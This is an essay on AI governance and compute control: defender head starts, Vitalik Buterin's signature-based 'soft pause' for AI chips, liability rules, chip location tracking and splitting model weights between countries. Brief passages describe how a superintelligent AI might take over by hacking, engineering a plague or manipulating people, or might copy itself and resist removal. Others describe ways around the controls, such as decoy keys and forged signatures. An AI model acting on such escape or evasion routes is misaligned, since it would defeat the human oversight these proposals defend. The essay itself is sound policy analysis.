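Critics of distributed defence reply that a defender has to protect everything because an attacker needs only one gap. If each of 1,000 hospitals has an independent 99% chance of being secure, the chance that all of them are secure is about 0.004%.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker can do with the gap. A criminal who breaks into one hospital hasn't broken into the other 999, so each hospital that improves its security reduces the total damage. The exception is a flaw in software that they all share, which exposes many targets at once. Mythos Preview found such a flaw in wolfSSL, a security program that billions of devices use. It would have let a criminal set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. A single repair can fix a shared flaw everywhere, provided everyone installs it.

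Disease works the other way round, because one release can reach the whole world but the defence doesn't have to reach everyone. If each case would otherwise infect three people, preventing just over two-thirds of infections will make the epidemic shrink, even though many people remain unprotected. The difficulty is getting that much protection in place everywhere before the release, including in countries that can't afford it.

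The criticism is most serious when the attacker is a superintelligent AI, which could search every system for gaps at once and wait until it had found enough. Buterin lists ways it might take over (hacking computers, making a plague, manipulating people) and proposes a defence against each. Those defences would surely make a takeover harder, but no one can test them against a superintelligent AI until one exists.

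### Should defenders get a head start?

Gates and defences can also work in sequence. A laboratory that develops a dangerous ability could give it to defenders first and to everyone else later. Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that fired Altman, argued for something similar in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She called the time between an ability first appearing at the frontier and spreading widely an "adaptation buffer", and thought governments should use that time to prepare for the spread instead of trying to prevent it. Anthropic gave much the same reason for Project Glasswing.

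The head start has to be longer than the time it takes to find a flaw, repair it and get people to install the repair. At two weeks for the repair and 43 days for installation, a typical serious flaw would need about two months. Open models trail closed ones by four to eight months on the estimates given earlier, which is long enough for software with a paid team but not for the volunteers with a four-year backlog. A laboratory that wants its head start to be useful should therefore pay people to check and repair flaws, as well as provide access to the model that finds them.

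This arrangement also suggests that access restrictions should end once an open model has the same ability as the restricted one. By then criminals can get that ability too, and defenders still waiting for permission are worse off than them.

AI laboratories need to restrict access to biological abilities for much longer. Suppliers could adopt DNA screening within months, but a country couldn't equip its buildings with air filters in that time. One laboratory can't keep an ability restricted for years if its competitors publish models that have it, so the rule would have to bind every laboratory, including those in China. Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because it is in as much danger as anyone else.

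Buterin could accept much of this, since a head start for defenders is a milder stopgap than his soft pause. The harder disagreement would come if the head start ended before the defences were ready. A supporter of licensing would extend the restrictions for another year, and perhaps another after that, which is how temporary powers tend to become permanent. Someone who distrusts every gatekeeper would have to lift the restrictions anyway, knowing that most buildings still had no air filters.

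## Chokepoints designed to need less trust

People who distrust gatekeepers might accept an emergency restriction if nobody could lift it for a friend or aim it at one company. Vitalik Buterin tries to build such a restriction into hardware with his proposed soft pause. It is still a chokepoint, because almost every large AI data centre worldwide would need the same permission each week to keep running.

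### One signature for every chip

The soft pause relies on digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that anyone can check with a matching public key. The system that Buterin sketched in 2025 would work roughly like this:

1. Manufacturers add a small, tamper-resistant security chip to all industrial-scale AI hardware and leave consumer devices alone.
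2. The security chip stores the public keys of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.
3. Each week, every body signs a fresh message, which could contain nothing but the date.
4. The hardware keeps running only if it receives all three signatures for that week.
5. To start a pause, a body stops signing, and the hardware shuts down within a week.

The message doesn't name any particular machine, so signatures that work for one machine work for all of them. If the three bodies signed for an army's data centre, anyone who got hold of the signatures could use them too. By contrast, a government can exempt its own army from a legal order to shut down.

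The signers could still cheat by handing their signatures privately to one favoured data centre. As an optional safeguard, Buterin suggests that the hardware require a zero-knowledge proof (a way to prove a statement without revealing anything else) that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where everyone else could copy them.

This design prevents the kind of bargain that ended the Fable 5 shutdown, when Anthropic promised the government early access and computing power. A signer couldn't offer one company such a deal, because it couldn't switch only that company's chips back on.

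Buterin expected AI's abilities to keep depending heavily on compute, especially early in a new generation of methods, so he thought cutting compute by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide a fast contest between people and a runaway AI. Until it was used, the switch would place little burden on developers. He saw the nuisance of connecting once a week as an advantage, since it would discourage governments from extending the scheme to laptops. He still favoured the idea in March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to AI data centres. According to *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (Basu, 2026), Buterin replied that being able to cut compute by 90 to 99% would be better than a complete halt.

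Random inspections could show whether owners had tampered with their hardware. If someone had altered 1% of the machines on a list, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. But the sample would miss any data centre whose machines aren't on the list.

### Who could stop the world's chips?

Any one of the three bodies can stop all the covered chips by doing nothing, and the other two can't overrule it, so the chips can keep running despite a pause only if all three act to allow it.

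This makes accidental shutdowns likely. Suppose each body independently misses one week in a hundred, perhaps because of a strike, a cyberattack or a lost key. All three sign in 0.99³, or about 97%, of weeks, so the chips stop in the other 3%. The bodies have to produce 156 signatures in a year, and the chance that they miss at least one is:

1 − 0.99^156 ≈ 79%

If any two signatures were enough, the chips would stop only when at least two bodies missed the same week:

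3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

| | All three must sign | Any two must sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accidental halt in a given week | 3% | 0.03% |
| Chance of an accidental halt within a year | 79% | 1.5% |
| Bodies needed to impose a pause | One | Two |
| Bodies needed to keep the chips running | Three | Two |
| Chance that a necessary pause doesn't happen | 0.8% | 10% |

The last row covers a real emergency, assuming each body has a 20% chance of signing anyway because of bad judgement or government pressure. Buterin's version is much better at stopping AI in an emergency but much worse at keeping it running otherwise.

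An accidental halt would be far more disruptive than the loss of Fable 5, because a missed signature would stop nearly every large model at once, while Fable 5's users could switch to another model.

Better organisation could prevent most accidental halts without changing who has a veto. Each body could divide its key among five officials, any three of whom could sign. If each official is unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others, the body fails to sign in about 0.12% of weeks, and the chance of a halt within a year falls from 79% to 17%. The bodies could also make each signature valid for four weeks to allow time to repair a failure, but a deliberate pause would then take up to four weeks to start.

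Deliberate misuse is harder to prevent. One body under a government's influence could threaten to stop the world's AI over a trade dispute. The all-or-nothing rule prevents this kind of pressure on a single company, but it does so by exposing everyone to it at once. Buterin didn't name the three bodies, and I think which bodies are chosen would matter more than the cryptography.

### Suing whoever caused the harm

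Buterin would try liability first, since it needs neither a switch nor signers. A court acts after somebody has caused damage, and it can apply the same general rule whatever the technology.

Buterin thought liability on users would create the best incentives, because users decide what to do with a model and developers often can't predict it. Users who feared a lawsuit would want tools that respond closely to their instructions, and would avoid autonomous systems that might do something catastrophic on their own. He also worried that developers held liable for every customer's actions might keep their models closed, demand identity documents, monitor conversations or refuse to serve whole regions.

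But many users couldn't pay for the damage. Suppose a user with $50,000 in assets starts a task that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million, but the user can lose at most $50,000, so their expected loss is only $50. The user therefore has no financial reason to spend $1,000 on a precaution, even if it would be well worth it for society. A company with $10 billion would take the precaution because it would face the whole expected cost.

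Buterin replied that a typical customer of an AI developer is rich enough to be worth suing, so developers would still compete to offer products that kept their customers out of court. He accepted that some users are poor or anonymous, so he thought some liability should also fall on developers and on deployers, who run models as a service. He compared this to a tax on control, under which a company that chooses to keep control of what it builds would have to use part of that control, say 20%, for public purposes.

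Deployer liability does little about open-weight models that people run themselves. Buterin considered this manageable because the most powerful models would probably be closed. The most powerful models are still closed in December 2026, but the best open ones are only months behind, so a model that nobody can sue over may soon have the abilities that worried him.

Liability can replace official permission only if defendants have enough money to pay damages themselves. If they don't, a law could require anyone who runs a powerful model to carry insurance, as American law does for nuclear plants. An insurer would then be a gatekeeper, because it could put a developer out of business by refusing to cover it.

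His proposal to hold owners liable for equipment that an AI hijacks would apply even to people who have never bought an AI product. A hospital could be sued after criminals broke into its systems, even if they got in through a flaw that its software supplier hadn't yet patched. A fairer rule might make owners liable only if they had left an available patch uninstalled for too long.

Buterin conceded that liability wouldn't restrain militaries and other actors above the law. He also warned against applying it everywhere, since small innovators need some freedom from lawsuits.

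### Proving where a chip is

The soft pause needs new hardware, but Buterin also pointed to simpler proposals that would make owners register AI chips and prove where they are. Engineers can check a chip's location by timing a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a key that its manufacturer installed, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes t seconds, the chip can be no further away than:

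d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, it is at most 750 km away. The Chinese mainland is over 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. A smuggler can delay the reply and make the chip look further away, but can't make it look closer. The way to beat the test is to extract the key and put it in a decoy near the server. Congested networks can also make an honest chip look distant, so the server has to repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

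*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated this method on Nvidia's H100 chips. But the method doesn't show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia would pass every test even if a Chinese company were renting it over the internet, and such rentals may supply more of China's compute than smuggling does.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would require a way to detect advanced American chips that someone had illegally diverted. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed three acceptable methods and let the Commerce Secretary add others:

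| Method | What it would show | How someone could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories on site | The chips were there on the day of the visit | Move chips in or out between visits |
| Periodic certification by an American company that controls the chips | The company says it can account for them | Lie, or fail to notice a theft |
| Timed messages to a trusted server | Whatever holds the chip's key is within a certain distance | Extract the key and use a decoy |

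The choice of method makes a large difference. Under the version of the act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, one method would be enough and the department would choose which one, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that "periodic" audits needn't be surprise audits, though nuclear inspectors have long made visits at short notice. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

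The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the report. In December 2025, Nvidia had announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips and might reveal which country the chips are in. The public and private statements could both be sincere, because a tool that a cooperative customer runs is much easier to build than one that works against a smuggler.

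Critics also fear what else the chips might do. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from a group that campaigns for the bill, replies that the bill forbids kill switches. But the passage it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (limiting where a chip will work). A company could still add either, and a later Congress could still demand them. The bill would not create Buterin's soft pause, though it would give inspectors a better list of chips.

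By 5 December 2026 the bill had not become law. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed an amendment that would begin with an assessment of possible tracking methods and of incentives for companies to adopt them. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the Senate's annual defence bill was expected to include the act and two other chip bills. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a set of chip bills that committee members wanted in the final defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress almost always passes the defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text later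 in December.

### Proving what a chip has done

An inspector can know where a chip is without knowing what it is computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed hardware that could show what a chip is computing without exposing a company's secrets. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

The design has two main parts. A "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip and checks its use against a rule. A secure enclosure around the hardware makes tampering difficult and detectable. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an "interlock" version, in which data going to and from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can block them.

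Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 operations. Each guarantee processor would count the operations on its own chip. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, so the chips would connect only to others with the same protection, over encrypted links, and their processors would combine the counts. The inspector would receive a signed statement that the run had stayed within the limit, without seeing the model or its training data. That could make inspections acceptable to countries that would never let a rival look inside their data centres.

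Counting operations, like counting chips, can't show whether a model is safe. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work even under a treaty that bans large training runs.

"Flexible" means officials could update the rules after the chips are sold. This helps with Buterin's complaint that rules become outdated, but it also brings back the gatekeeper. If one government can send the update, it can turn a safety limit into a ban on its opponents' models. The soft pause is safer in this respect because its signers can only approve or refuse everyone at once. Chips with updatable rules would need similar protection, such as requiring several countries to sign each update and publishing it before it takes effect.

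Some of the necessary technology already exists. An H100 can prove its identity and sign a report on its own configuration, and banks use security modules that erase their keys when somebody opens the case. But in 2025 the full system existed only as designs, and the AI chips on sale could not enforce a treaty limit. The task is harder than protecting a bank's keys from thieves, because the attacker may be the chip's owner, with a national laboratory and months to work on it. Designers can limit the damage by giving every chip a different key, so that breaking into one chip doesn't compromise the others.

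### Splitting a model between countries

The soft pause controls chips, but using a finished model could also require several parties' consent. In his 2026 essay, Buterin proposed what EconoTimes describes as a "transparent sandbox", with a model's weights physically split among several jurisdictions so that no one organisation could easily control them all.

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. If a model has 80 layers, four countries could hold 20 each. Every request would pass through all four, and any one country could stop the model by switching off its layers. A head of state or company executive who wanted to use it for a coup would need help from the other three countries.

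This makes the model slower, because it produces text one token at a time and every token has to pass through all the layers. If each trip between countries takes 50 milliseconds, a token takes at least 200 milliseconds, so a 10,000-token answer would take over half an hour. The four sites could serve many people at once, so their total output needn't fall nearly as much.

Someone could still steal the model by bribing one employee in each country, even if it took a year to reach all four. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) studies how several participants can train and run a model while none of them ever has all the weights. Its 2025 version describes a system that makes parts of the model from different times incompatible by regularly applying random mathematical changes at the boundaries between the parts. The changes cancel out when every part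 is current.

Suppose each layer of the model is a single number, and the model multiplies its input by 3 and then by 4, for a total of 12. In January the system doubles the first number and halves the second, which makes them 6 and 2. In February it goes back to the original numbers, multiplies the first by 5 and divides the second by 5, which makes them 15 and 0.8. Both pairs multiply to 12. A thief who takes the first number in January and the second in February gets 6 × 0.8, or 4.8, which is useless. A real model uses large matrices, but the principle is the same.

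If one laboratory trains the model and splits it later, everyone has to trust the laboratory to delete its copy. Training the model in pieces from the start avoids this, though today's distributed training is far from the frontier. Splitting the weights also doesn't prevent distillation, since users still receive the model's answers.

An international project could use such a split. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends at least a temporary monopoly on human-level AI, so that the developer has time to slow down, but argues that no single country should end up controlling superintelligence. A monopoly that several countries have to operate together might satisfy both conditions, though people outside those countries would still depend on them.

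### Old chips, rival chips and idle chips

Every chip that someone makes before the soft pause begins would lack the security chip. The computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5 times a year. If the total stock grew at that rate and every new chip joined the scheme immediately, older chips would make up this share of the stock after t years:

1 / 2.5^t

That is 40% after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. A pause could cut the total by 90% only after about two and a half years, and by 99% after five. Manufacturers would also need time to design the hardware. So for someone who expects superintelligence within three years, the soft pause probably comes too late unless inspectors can shut down the older data centres by other means. Petrie and Aarne also considered adding hardware to existing chips or changing their firmware, the chips' built-in software. Firmware would be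 quicker to install but generally gives less protection against an owner with physical access.

The security chips also need an honest manufacturer. A dishonest one could leave a secret way around the signature check, or make a special batch without the check for its country's army. Publishing the design lets outsiders find mistakes in it, but they would still have to confirm that the factory followed it. They could cut open a random sample of chips and examine the circuits.

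The signature method may also need replacing, given the push for post-quantum cryptography that Mowshowitz reported. If a chip has an older method fixed in its circuits, the signatures it accepts could become easy to forge while it is still in use, and anyone who could forge them could keep the chip running during a pause.

Countries that refuse to join would be a bigger problem. ChinaTalk estimates that by spring 2026 Chinese manufacturers had supplied China with compute equivalent to about 900,000 H100s, out of a world total of roughly 20 million. If the scheme covered all other compute and cut it by 95%, those Chinese-made chips would have about as much computing power as everything still running under the scheme. After a 99% cut, they would have nearly five times as much. The United States therefore couldn't safely pause without China, and China would have the same worry about any American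 chips outside the scheme.

There is some public support for slowing AI down. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But people who think so may still object to letting an international body switch off American data centres, including the Pentagon's. Buterin's requirement that the rule bind everyone equally makes it fairer, but also makes the most powerful governments less likely to sign.

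Idle chips would also pose the same danger as the stockpile under Plan A. If 95% of the chips stood idle for a year and the signers then resumed signing, available compute would jump twentyfold within days. The signers couldn't restart a few chips at a time, because the same signatures work for all of them. Designers could fix this by randomly assigning every chip to one of ten groups, each with its own weekly message. The signers could then restart a tenth of the world's chips at a time, and random assignment would make it hard to favour a particular owner.

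### Rules for the people with the keys

A signer could misuse even a perfectly built switch, so the treaty that created the switch would need rules about when to use it. Buterin imagined a pause after warning signs that a near-superintelligent AI was starting to act in ways that risked catastrophe. Two honest people could disagree for months about whether those signs had appeared. The signers should therefore publish in advance what evidence would make them stop signing, and explain each decision in those terms. For example, they might say they would stop if a test showed that an AI could copy itself onto other computers and resist removal. Specific criteria will miss some dangers, so the signers would also need a way to act, for a few weeks at most, on a danger nobody had listed.

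Buterin wanted a pause of one or two years, but nothing in his sketch would end it if the signers kept refusing. Chip designers could make a pause harder to prolong by having the hardware require fewer signatures the longer it goes without a full set. It might normally require all three, but accept two after four weeks and one after six months. One body could then stop the chips for four weeks and two could stop them for six months, but a longer pause would need all three to refuse. This would also limit the damage from a lost key or a political grudge. The chips would need a clock that their owners couldn't set forward.

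An appeal would be harder to arrange than in an ordinary licensing dispute. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so a company ruined by a pause couldn't simply sue the signers. The treaty would have to create a tribunal that could hear a case within days and order a body to sign again. People who thought the signers were ignoring a danger should also be able to bring a case.

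The three bodies would also have to avoid the shared mistakes and pressures that can make several votes count as one. They should have separate budgets, keep their keys in different countries and get technical advice from different people.

The signers would also need to practise using the off switch. Once designers had divided the chips into random groups, the signers could announce a test and withhold one group's signatures for a week. Inspectors could then count how many of those chips stopped and find out, before an emergency, which owners had a way around the switch.
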